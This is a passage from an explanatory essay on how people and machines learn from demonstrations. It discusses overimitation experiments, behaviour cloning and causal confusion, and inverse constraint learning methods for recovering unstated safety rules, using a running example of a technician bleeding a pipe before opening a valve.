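Nobody in the group that received no theory worked out the correct one, so passing it on gave people an understanding they were unlikely to reach alone in five tries. Only one person in that group wrote down the misleading theory before trying the wheel, and nobody did afterwards. But 30% of the people who were given the misleading theory still believed it, or at least wrote it down, after testing the wheel, even though they had accurate feedback after every try and could earn money by finding a better design.

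People given the misleading theory kept experimenting. Every group tried nearly five different designs in five tries, and Derex and colleagues found that people were about as willing to change their first design after reading the misleading theory as after reading the correct one. But those with the misleading theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and seldom built one that could have shown them what they were missing.

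People who received the misleading theory did about as well on the final design as people who received no theory, although a group of 40 is too small to rule out a moderate loss. A wheel can fit the misleading theory and still have all its weights fairly close to the axle. Someone who moves the weights inward will see the wheel speed up and may credit the theory, when the real cause is lower inertia.

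The experiment tested only one handover of each theory. If 30% of people kept the misleading theory each time and nobody reinvented it, fewer than 3% of chains would still have it after three handovers. The correct theory would survive in about 9%. These figures probably understate how long real traditions last, because learners usually hear a traditional belief many times and from many people, whereas in the experiment the theory disappeared from the screen before the first try.

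### Keeping the useless with the useful

Suppose someone ties a ribbon to a spoke of a fast wheel. A faithful copier will keep both the ribbon and the positions of the weights. If the ribbon is too light to affect the speed, the results will never give anyone a reason to remove it. A weight whose position matters can also stay in place without anyone knowing why. Copying therefore preserves both features that work for unknown reasons and features that do nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to leave a feature out and see whether the speed changes.

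With the wheel, that test takes less than a minute, but with cassava it could take years. The wheel experiments are therefore good evidence that people can improve a tool when they can see how well it works, but much weaker evidence about how people could have developed a precaution against slow poisoning.

Even experts can keep a bad feature for years. Derex and colleagues give the example of early aircraft gas turbines, whose blades were attached to a central disc. Designers had put the attachment point too close to the part of the blade that sat in the hot exhaust, so the disc overheated. Engineers responded by making the disc from a steel that was heavy, expensive and less reliable. Almost a decade passed before they solved the problem by moving the attachment point farther away. They presumably knew that metal conducts heat, but that did not help until someone questioned the position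 they had inherited.

An unexplained recipe also becomes a liability when the causes change. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, each person in a chain did a fishing task and passed advice to the next. When conditions stayed the same, people mostly advised which bait to use, and catches improved over six generations. When conditions varied between generations, people more often advised which fish to aim for, and this advice was still useful after the baits had changed. But many still recommended a bait, which probably misled the next person, and these chains did not improve. Conditions never changed during a person's own turn, so they couldn't know that their advice would soon be out of date.

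## What do machines lose by inferring goals, and what by copying actions?

Machines that learn from demonstrations can copy a person's actions or infer her goal, much as people in the fishing chains could pass on which bait to use or which fish to aim for. Because engineers decide exactly what a machine records, they can trace step by step how each method goes wrong.

### A valve and an unrecorded pressure

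Suppose a technician fills a tank every morning by opening a valve at the end of a pipe. First she spends two minutes bleeding the pipe, which means opening a small screw to let out trapped pressure and then closing it again. Opening the valve takes another minute. If she did not bleed the pipe, the pressure could burst a seal. A machine learns from her, but it records only the valve and the tank:

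| Moment | Valve | Tank | Pressure (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bleeding | Closed | Empty | High |
| After bleeding | Closed | Empty | Normal |
| After opening the valve | Open | Filling | Normal |

The machine cannot distinguish the first two rows. Suppose it uses inverse reinforcement learning and estimates a reward that adds *w* for a full tank and subtracts *k* for each minute of work. Bleeding changes nothing that the machine records, so it has no value of its own in this reward. The technician's routine yields *w* − 3*k*, while opening the valve at once would yield *w* − *k*. If *k* is positive, a planner that maximises this reward will skip the bleed.

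The planner must also predict that the valve will work without bleeding. It will predict this if its model of the plant uses only the recorded variables, because opening a closed valve filled the tank in every demonstration.

Methods of this kind often assume that people usually choose the better of two routines but sometimes make mistakes. On that assumption, the technician should bleed the pipe at most half the time, so the chance of seeing her do it ten times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. An engineer who checked this would have good reason to suspect a missing variable, but a program that only looks for the best-fitting reward will still produce a reward.

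Behaviour cloning can keep the bleed simply because the technician always did it. But in the training data, "valve closed, tank empty" is followed by bleeding half the time and by opening the valve the other half. A clone that uses only the current state will therefore open the valve without bleeding first on about half of all mornings. To copy the routine reliably, it also needs a record of what it has just done.

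Trial runs might not expose the planner's mistake. If the pressure is dangerous on one morning in 20, ten mornings without bleeding have a 60% chance of passing without trouble.

### When the plant changes

Suppose engineers rebuild the plant so that the old valve leads to a drain and a new valve on another pipe fills the tank. The clone bleeds the old pipe, opens the old valve and sends the water down the drain. The planner, given a drawing of the new pipes, looks for a way to fill the tank and opens the new valve, but it still doesn't bleed the pipe.

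Real robots can learn to handle some changes of layout if their training includes them. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on more than 50 tasks, each of which began with a video of a person. For example, after the person made tea with a tea bag, the robot might find the same objects in the same places, the tea bag somewhere else, loose tea leaves, or only matcha powder, which it would have to mix instead of steep. Performance held up in the first three kinds of scene but collapsed in the fourth, where the robot needed a different kind of object to achieve the same purpose. On tasks that were not in their training, all nine models succeeded less than 13% of the time.

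Goal inference should help with this kind of problem. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot looks for a short program that would explain a few demonstrations, then plans its own way to satisfy it in a new scene. But a test that rewards robots for finding substitutes cannot show when a substitute is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues omitted the hardest level for a few tasks where a substitution would make no sense or be unsafe, such as handling hazardous liquids in a laboratory. Hidden steps probably matter most in tasks like these.

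### Braking because the brake light is on

The clone needed its last action as an input in order to remember the bleed, but extra inputs like this can cause a different failure, called causal confusion. A clone with this problem learns the right action but attaches it to the wrong cue.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a machine that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The machine learns to brake when the light is on, so it fails on the road. An identical machine that cannot see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

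A made-up example shows why ordinary checks miss the mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames out of every 200. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. But a machine following this rule can never start to brake, because the light comes on only after someone presses the brake, and the driver who did that in the recordings is no longer driving.

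De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to what the clone could observe. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. Clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the clones with the extra information predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

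They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in a realistic video game. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision figures varied widely, so the difference in distance is clearer evidence that it drove worse.

Causal confusion differs from overimitation. A child who taps the box performs an action that does nothing, while the confused clone performs a useful action at the wrong time. In both cases, the demonstration does not show what matters and what merely accompanies it.

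De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train a single policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, try out different subsets, and keep the inputs that go with higher scores. In Pong, their software reduced each image to 30 features, which gives over a billion subsets, so they estimated the value of each feature separately. The method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. In two of the simpler tasks, it needed only tens of trial runs. Asking the expert what to do when the candidate policies disagreed also helped in those two tasks, but not in the video games.

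De Haan and colleagues tested this only in fairly simple simulations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a narrower method for cases where the misleading cue is the machine's own previous action. This method needs recordings but no trial runs.

Trial runs also help only if the score reveals the failure. At the plant, a clone that ignored its last action would often skip the bleed. On 19 mornings out of 20, skipping it would save two minutes and do no harm, so a short series of trials could favour the more dangerous version.

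More recordings will not solve the problem if the real cause is missing from them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. Similarly, the technician might read a gauge that the machine cannot see and, when the pressure is high, put on gloves and bleed the pipe for longer. A clone could then learn to bleed the pipe for longer when it sees gloves. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that one family of methods for making clones more robust changes which situations count most in training but still relies on the recorded link between what the machine observes and what the expert does, which is misleading when there is a hidden cause.

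### Asking the teacher what matters

In another approach, the teacher points out the right cues. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. Reaching for the cup and reaching for the spot beside the bowl both fit the demonstrations perfectly, and so does any average of the two. If the bowl later moves 30 cm and the cup doesn't, a robot that learned to average the two equally will miss the cup by 15 cm.

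In their system, the teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter and says things like "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. The software blanks out the rest of each training image, and the robot then learns to pick out the same features from ordinary images without markers or speech.

Ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes with the markers and speech and five minutes without them. Using the markers and speech left time for about nine demonstrations instead of 11. Dai and colleagues then trained each version of the robot on about seven minutes of the pooled data. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with the markers and speech and about 40% with ordinary cloning. They tested only nine arrangements of the objects. Eight of the ten teachers had also interacted with robots before, so the gap might be smaller with complete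 beginners.

The method depends on the teacher knowing what matters. A technician who bleeds the pipe out of habit would have no reason to mark the pressure gauge, so the software would blank it out.

Research from 2026 shows that causal confusion is still a problem. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each motion appeared more often with one background colour, which gave the robot a misleading cue. The researchers traced its failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the training data, after which it succeeded 84% of the time. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports that when robot models follow written instructions, a familiar scene can override the instruction. Its remedy is to work out what the model would do without an instruction and use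 that to reduce the scene's influence. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes several other systems that respond to irrelevant objects.

### Weighing actions, results and effort

A machine does not have to choose between copying and goal inference once and for all. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2009) combines three scores for each possible course of action:

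total score = λ_B × *Q*_B + λ_E × *Q*_E + λ_I × *Q*_I

*Q*_B reflects the learner's own preferences, mainly for saving effort. *Q*_E is higher for actions that lead quickly to the result the demonstrator produced. *Q*_I is higher for actions that fit what she seems to have intended. The three weights add up to 1. An intention can include doing an action for its own sake, so if the demonstrator took a long route when a short one was available, the model infers that she meant to.

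Lopes and colleagues used the model to simulate Horner and Whiten's experiment. With the clear box, the learner knows it can go straight to the front hole. Suppose, for simplicity, that this short route scores 1 for effort, 1 for the result and 0 for intention, and that the long route, which includes the useless hole, scores the reverse. The learner will then take the long route only if λ_I, the weight on intention, is above 0.5. In the actual simulations, the learner used the useless hole more often as λ_I rose. The model therefore behaves like the children when λ_I is high and like the chimpanzees when it is low.

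With the opaque box, the simulated learner always used both holes, whatever the weights. Lopes and colleagues represented opacity by removing the short route from what the learner knew, so even a learner that gave weight only to the result had no other way to get it. The valve planner assumed instead that a short cut nobody had demonstrated would work. If it had treated such short cuts as impossible, it would have kept the bleed, but it would also have kept every pointless habit and could not have used the new valve. How a goal-inferring machine handles a puzzling step therefore depends heavily on what its designers let it assume about untried actions.

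The model shows that one mechanism could produce both species' behaviour. It does not show that one mechanism does, because Lopes and colleagues chose the weights to fit the results. They say that the model does not explain why children should care so much about intentions, and they give no method for setting the weights. Charpentier and colleagues proposed a rule for people that relies more on goal inference when the goal is clear. That rule would not help at the plant, because the technician's goal is obvious, so the machine would lean towards inferring it and skip the bleed.

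A machine that puts a high weight on intention would keep the bleed, because the technician chose to do it when they could have opened the valve directly. For the same reason, it would also keep a tap on the pipe that the technician made only for luck.

### Robots that copy a detour only when nothing forced it

Infants copy an odd action less often if the demonstrator had no choice, as they did when the adult at the lamp had her hands full. Psychologists call this rational imitation. In *Rational imitation for robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) gave this ability to a small humanoid robot that watched another robot walk to a goal.

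The imitator plans the path it would have taken in the demonstrator's place, given any obstacles, and compares its length with that of the demonstrated path. If the difference is above a threshold, it adds the halfway point of the demonstrated path as another goal and plans again. It keeps adding points until its plan is about as long as the demonstrated path.

Suppose the demonstrator walks 3 metres when the direct path is 2 metres. If nothing blocks the direct path, the extra metre needs explaining, so the imitator adds the halfway point to the inferred goal and copies the detour. If an obstacle blocks the direct path, the imitator would also have planned a 3-metre path, so there is nothing to explain and it simply walks to the goal from wherever it starts. The robots in the experiment behaved this way.

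The rule responds to any large difference, so the imitator can also learn from a demonstrator that does better than expected. In a second experiment, the imitator's map left out part of the floor, so it took a detour. After watching the other robot walk straight across, the imitator did the same.

This approach is useful when causes are hidden, because an imitator that cannot see the obstacle will treat the detour as unforced and copy it. A machine using the same rule would keep the two-minute bleed because it could not otherwise explain the time spent. But it would drop an unexplained step that took only a second, because the difference would be below the threshold. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the machine should keep that step, because the less time a step takes, the lower the chance of it mattering has to be to justify keeping it. To preserve quick precautions, the threshold would have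 to account for what could go wrong.

Vanderelst and Winfield see copying partly as a way for a learner to find out how much effort an unfamiliar action takes. A robot can measure this for a path by walking it. But bleeding the pipe once would confirm only that the step takes two minutes, not that it protects the seal.

### Do language models copy useless steps?

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) left open whether large language models, like children, skip causally inefficient actions when they imitate. There is still little direct evidence, and the closest test concerns social rules rather than physical causes.

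In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer difficult exam questions with help from two others. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed an unstated rule, such as including a tick symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." Learning the rule could help the newcomer because discussion improved its answers. It mostly failed to learn the rule on its own, even with a record of past discussions, so the researchers added a component that analyzed the exchanges and edited the newcomer's messages to follow the rule.

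They then gave the established models individual habits unrelated to the rule. The systems copied these habits too, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most. In one case, the rule required a single symbol, but the system described it as also requiring a second symbol, the word "side", and the invented word "velmish". Comparing the two established models could have helped, because a habit that only one of them has cannot be a condition for taking part.

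Copying a harmless habit may be a sensible precaution, so Wynn and colleagues also tested habits that got in the way of answering. They limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as opening with a sonnet, which left little room for an answer. In the strongest model they had used to edit the messages, accuracy and success in following the rule both fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that it kept copying the habits. The word limit alone may have caused some of the decline, but the decline was greatest in the systems that had copied most before. Children, by contrast, copied less in Keupp and colleagues' 2016 experiment when a useless step wasted materials.

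The experiment had no equivalent of the clear box, so it does not show whether language models copy more when causes are hidden. *ATLaS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not show this either, but it does suggest that copying everything can make a model worse. In that study, a model trained only on the expert steps judged critical, roughly 30% of the total, did better than one trained on all of them.

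A closer equivalent would be to give a model the records of ten mornings at the plant and ask it to fill the tank. Only some versions would include a diagram showing that the bleed screw connects to nothing. A model that responds to opacity should keep the bleed step more often when it has no diagram. Researchers could also vary how long the bleed takes and how much a burst seal would cost, to see whether the model weighs one against the other.

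They would need to distinguish deliberate omissions from mistakes, however. *SIGIL* (2026) reports that agents built on language models may skip required steps or do them in the wrong order even when they have written instructions. A model that left out the bleed might have inferred that it was useless or skipped it by mistake. The records should therefore include some steps whose purpose is explained, so that researchers can see how often the model leaves those out too.

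## Can a machine recover safety rules that nobody stated?

The planner at the plant skipped the bleed because it predicted that opening the valve at once would fill the tank two minutes sooner. A machine could use the same prediction to conclude that it should keep the bleed. If a technician wants a full tank and doesn't want to waste time, yet passes up an easy shortcut every morning, something probably forbids the shortcut. Inverse constraint learning uses this reasoning to infer a demonstrator's unstated limits.

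Inferring limits from demonstrations suits opaque procedures because the demonstrator need not know the reason for a limit. Suppose a robot knows that the bean cook wants tender beans with little effort, and notices that she never uses the slow cooker. It can infer a rule against slow cookers even if she has never heard of the toxin, as long as she keeps avoiding them.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an early method for inferring unstated limits from a demonstrator's behaviour. The program generated paths that would have scored higher than the demonstrator's, then searched for the limit among the places that only those paths visited. Usually many different limits would explain the same behaviour, and the program had no principled way to rank them.

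### How strong is the evidence for a rule?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a ranking. They assume that the demonstrator usually takes a path with a high reward but sometimes takes a worse one. The probability of an allowed path ξ with reward *R*(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all allowed paths. Forbidden paths have a probability of zero.

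Now suppose the machine considers forbidding a region, and that paths through this region held a share *m* of the probability. Removing them shrinks *Z* to (1 − *m*)*Z*, so every remaining path becomes 1/(1 − *m*) times as likely. If *N* demonstrations all avoid the region, the rule multiplies their combined likelihood by

1 / (1 − *m*)ᴺ.

With *m* at 0.3 and ten demonstrations, the factor is about 35. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how tempting the region was:

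| Share of probability in the region | Factor after 10 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a factor of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 354 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 34 |
| 30% | 35 | 10 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 billion | 2 |

A factor of 35 multiplies the starting odds that a rule is real. If the machine started with a 1% probability that the region was forbidden, ten demonstrations would raise it to about 26%. Scobee and Sastry treat all the candidate rules as equally plausible at the start, so their method picks the one with the highest likelihood.

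Without a limit, this method would always forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small rule at a time, each covering a single place, action or feature. They choose the rule that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when another rule would hardly improve the match with the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that penalizes larger forbidden sets.

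In one test, 16 volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. The program had learned which routes people preferred from earlier walks through the empty room. It correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but also marked three one-foot squares of floor that were free. In a simulated grid, it recovered most of the rules from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed.

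### Letting a learner find the shortcuts

A program cannot list every path open to a robot that moves continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) extended the likelihood method to such cases by representing the rule with a neural network. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as a game between two players.

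The inner step trains a learner to earn as much reward as it can under the current rule. At first there is no rule, so the learner takes every shortcut. The outer step then compares the learner with the expert and chooses a cost function *c* that makes

*J*(learner, *c*) − *J*(expert, *c*)

as large as possible, where *J* is the total cost a policy is expected to run up. In effect, the outer step forbids what the learner does and the expert does not. The two steps alternate, and the outer step takes earlier learners into account so that old shortcuts do not come back.

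Suppose a warehouse worker always walks 40 metres to a shelf, although there are routes of 20 and 30 metres. In the first round, the learner takes the 20-metre route and the outer step forbids it. In the second, the learner takes the 30-metre route and the outer step forbids that too. In the third, the learner walks 40 metres, like the worker, and training can stop. If there is also a 50-metre route with a hole in the floor, neither step considers it, because the learner always has a shorter route available.

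Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, this loop produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The guarantee holds even if the learned rule is wrong about places the expert never went, because it covers only the task the expert demonstrated.

### Why several goals help

A rule learned from one task is often much too strict. Many training methods reward the learner for trying varied behaviour, so it wanders everywhere, which pushes the outer step to forbid every place the expert did not visit. The warehouse robot might learn to stay out of half the building because the expert never had anything to fetch there.

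Demonstrations with other goals correct this. If the worker avoids two aisles on the way to one shelf but walks down one of them to reach another shelf, only the other aisle can still be forbidden. This assumes that the same rules apply to both tasks, which is plausible for rules such as not breaking plates.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a machine can recover unstated safety rules, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. They had demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their answers also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

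Recovering a rule exactly would take far more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided that the rule reduces every expert's reward. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 81 squares and eight moves, so it would need 648 policies. Kim and colleagues therefore think exact recovery is the wrong aim. If new tasks resemble the old ones, a robot can be safe on average without recovering the rule everywhere.

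### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use learned rules to build a safety filter. Their starting point is a simple controller that heads for the goal and ignores danger. The filter relies on a barrier function, which scores how safe each state is, and changes the controller's commands as little as possible to keep the robot in safe states. Normally an engineer has to label states as safe or unsafe to train the barrier function. Yang and Sibai had a learned constraint supply the labels, and compared the result with a filter trained on the true ones:

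| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Reached goal, learned labels | Reached goal, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% | 0% | 81% | 86% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Drone | 17% | 1.5% | 77% | 98% |

Learned labels were nearly as good as true ones on the first three tasks but much worse for the drone. A slower version of the training cut the drone's collisions to 9%. With two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, the drone crashed on 66% and 75% of runs. The results also depend on the threshold score at which the program starts to call a state unsafe, and a bad choice can ruin the filter.

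Human demonstrations are a harder test. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how closely each state resembles those the human visited, rather than trying to write down a rule. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and discourages the robot from valuing any action more highly than what the human did in the most similar state. The robot can therefore learn to return to familiar states after leaving them.

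| Task | Safety cost without demonstrations | Safety cost with SafeQIL | Reward with SafeQIL | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Move in a circle | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with an ordinary learner that optimized only for reward. But the human's safety cost was zero on all four tasks, and the human also earned more reward on three of them. An earlier method, VICRL, had lower safety costs than SafeQIL on three tasks, but its reward collapsed on two of those.

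The box-pushing task exposes a weakness in the basic idea. The ordinary learner earned only 1.5, against the human's 7.5, even though it had no constraints. When a learner is this much less skilled than the demonstrator, many of the differences between their behavior will be the learner's mistakes. A program that forbids whatever the learner does and the human does not will then learn rules against those mistakes, not just against unsafe actions.

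Most of these methods also let the learner break rules during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not at a real plant. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents two ways to learn the rules from safe demonstrations alone.

The first method uses the mathematics of optimal choices. Suppose a forklift driver gets a reward of −(*x* − 10)² for stopping *x* metres along an aisle. The reward is highest at 10 metres, but she always stops at 6, where it is still rising at a rate of 8 per metre. She would go further if she could, so a limit must be stopping her at exactly 6 metres. If she stopped at 10, the slope would be zero, and the machine would learn only that any limit lies at 10 metres or beyond. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy conditions of this kind, known as the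 Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, at each step of the demonstrations.

The second way is to simulate shortcuts without taking them. The program uses the safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results with the model, and keeps the versions that would have earned more reward than the expert did, including the value of the state they end in. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert behaved optimally and the predictions are correct, any such version must break a rule. The program therefore trains the network to treat these simulated paths as forbidden.

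In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned forbidden area and the real one, divided by the total area that either covered, averaged 0.71. The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trained on data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from an average of 88 steps per 1,000 to 3, while reward fell by about a tenth. The method still requires a known reward, and the quality of its imagined shortcuts depends on how accurate its predictions are about movements that nobody demonstrated.

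### A rule that depends on the robot

A safe driver avoids hitting a tree, and she also avoids every position and speed from which she could no longer miss it. Both are absent from her demonstrations, so a machine learning from them cannot tell them apart. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the machine learns the whole set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just where the tree is. Engineers call this set the backward reachable tube.

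This set depends on what the vehicle can do. For example, a car that can brake but not steer might be approaching a wall at 20 metres per second. If it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. With brakes half as strong, it needs 50 metres. A machine would therefore learn a different set of rules from each car, even though the wall is the same.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, and about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The rules learned from each car resembled the unavoidable-failure set they had calculated directly for that car. For the agile car, this set was nearly the same as the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues think people have assumed that the method recovers the true danger because agile robots are common in this research. Their agility may also help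 explain why Malik and colleagues could transfer their learned rules to simulated agents with different bodies.

A rule learned from the car with weak brakes would make the car with stronger brakes stop 25 metres earlier than necessary. A rule learned from the car with stronger brakes can work for the other car if that car plans ahead using its own braking ability. But if it only checked its current state against the rule, it would start braking 25 metres from the wall and hit it at about 14 metres per second.

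The same problem would arise at the plant. A rule against opening the valve without bleeding the pipe depends on the strength of the seal as well as the pressure. If engineers fitted a seal that could withstand the pressure, the bleed would become unnecessary, but no one could tell that from the learned rule. For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning rules from several machines with different abilities and keeping only the prohibitions common to all of them, which should reflect the true danger more closely.

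### Preferences, habits and untested rules

All these inferences depend on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume the reward is known. The technician might bleed the pipe because a rule requires it or because she enjoys doing it. These explanations predict different behavior only when the effort required changes. If the job took an hour and she still did it, a mild preference would no longer explain it well. If the assumed reward leaves out something harmless, such as her liking for the shady side of the yard, the machine may conclude that the sunny side is forbidden.

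Habits cause the same trouble. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if their expert departs from the simple controller for a reason unrelated to safety, the program will learn to forbid safe states. At the plant, a tap on the pipe for luck looks like the bleed, because both take time and neither seems to help. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, seeing either one on ten mornings multiplies the likelihood of a rule requiring it by at least 1,024.

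That factor is strong evidence that the technician follows a rule, but not that breaking the rule would do harm. To apply the keep-or-drop rule, a machine would still need other evidence that the step matters. So inverse constraint learning, like faithful copying, reproduces the demonstrator's superstitions, although it can plan a new route when the goal moves, which a clone cannot.

The machine also tolerates fewer mistakes in demonstrations than a human copier does. In Scobee and Sastry's model, one demonstration that breaks a rule reduces the rule's likelihood to zero. If the technician forgot the bleed on one morning in a hundred, and the pressure happened to be safe that day, as it was on 95% of mornings, the machine could no longer learn the rule from the full record. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the rule, so that a machine could learn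 rules that people generally follow.

The table of likelihoods shows why some rules go undetected. When a region holds only 1% of the probability, ten demonstrations that avoid it provide almost no evidence of a rule. Missing the rule is harmless until the goal changes. A robot sent to the upper left of Scobee and Sastry's grid would tend to use the forbidden move that they had failed to identify. Methods that forbid everything unfamiliar avoid this mistake, but they let the robot do hardly anything new.

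A machine can also request the demonstrations it lacks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that estimates the unknown limits, uses the estimate to choose a start and a goal, and requests a demonstration between them. It recovered limits more accurately than a program that chose starts and goals at random, in simulation and on real hardware. This should help with rules that did not come up in earlier tasks, provided the demonstrator follows the rule in the new situation, which may not happen if, for example, a technician bleeds one pipe out of habit and does not think to bleed another.

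### Rules about order

Most of these methods infer rules that forbid places, or actions in particular places. The hidden step at the plant requires a rule about order instead: do not open the valve before bleeding the pipe.

A machine that considers only the current state cannot express the rule that the bleed must come before the valve is opened. Its record of the state is the same before and after the bleed, so a ban on opening the valve in that state would forbid what the technician does every morning. The technician's actions would have zero likelihood under that ban, so the machine would have to reject it however many mornings it observed.

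As with the clone, the remedy is memory, in this case of whether the technician has bled the pipe yet:

| Valve | Tank | Bled yet? | What the technician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Empty | No | Bleeds the pipe |
| Closed | Empty | Yes | Opens the valve |

She never opens the valve in the first row, so the machine can forbid opening it there and allow it in the second. The earlier arithmetic then applies unchanged.

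It is hard to know what the robot should remember. Researchers often write rules about order in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this notation, the rule at the plant is "valve stays closed until pipe bled". A program can turn such a formula into a small automaton, which moves between a few states as events occur. The program then adds the automaton's current state to what the robot observes. For the plant's rule, the automaton needs three states: not yet bled, bled, and rule broken.

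*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) limits the search to formulas that fit a template, part of which lists pairs of subtasks where one must come before the other. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) describes a method that can also learn the structure of the formula. It generates more efficient paths than the demonstrator's and looks for formulas that rule them out, similar to how Chou and colleagues found forbidden places.

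*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines temporal logic with the two-level loop. In the outer step, a genetic algorithm evolves formulas, keeping those that every demonstration satisfies and that the learners' paths most often break. The inner step trains a new learner to maximize reward while obeying the best formula so far. The search is large because even the simplest formulas number 6*n* + 8*n*² for a robot with *n* measurements, or 860 for ten measurements, before the algorithm starts combining them.

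One of Cho and colleagues' tasks has the same form as the rule at the plant. The robot must avoid blue areas until it has reached a green one, and must always avoid red. From 20 demonstrations, the program recovered a formula nearly identical to the true rule. When they tested paths that obeyed this formula in a new setting, only 1.3% broke the true rule. The figure was 18.5% for a task that required visiting red, green and blue in that order.

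Learning to act on a formula was harder than finding it. In new settings, robots trained with the learned rules broke the true rule in as many as 63% of attempts to put a peg into a shallow hole. However, a single brief violation counted as a failure, and most violations were small. Five earlier methods, none designed for rules of this kind, did worse, failing more than 85% of the time in all but one case. A real robot arm also inserted the peg into holes at three new angles, after four hours of training for each angle.

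Cho and colleagues gave the program the measurements it needed, such as the distance to each coloured area. At the plant, someone would have to make sure that the machine recorded the bleed. The more a machine remembers, the more habits it can mistake for rules. A technician who does ten steps in the same order every morning satisfies 45 possible rules of the form "not B before A". If the order made no difference to the reward, each of those rules would exclude half of the possible orders, so each morning would double the rule's likelihood. One demonstration in a different order would eliminate many of the false rules, and the easiest way to get one may be to watch a second technician who learned the job from somebody else.

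## How can a robot tell which steps of a demonstration are essential?

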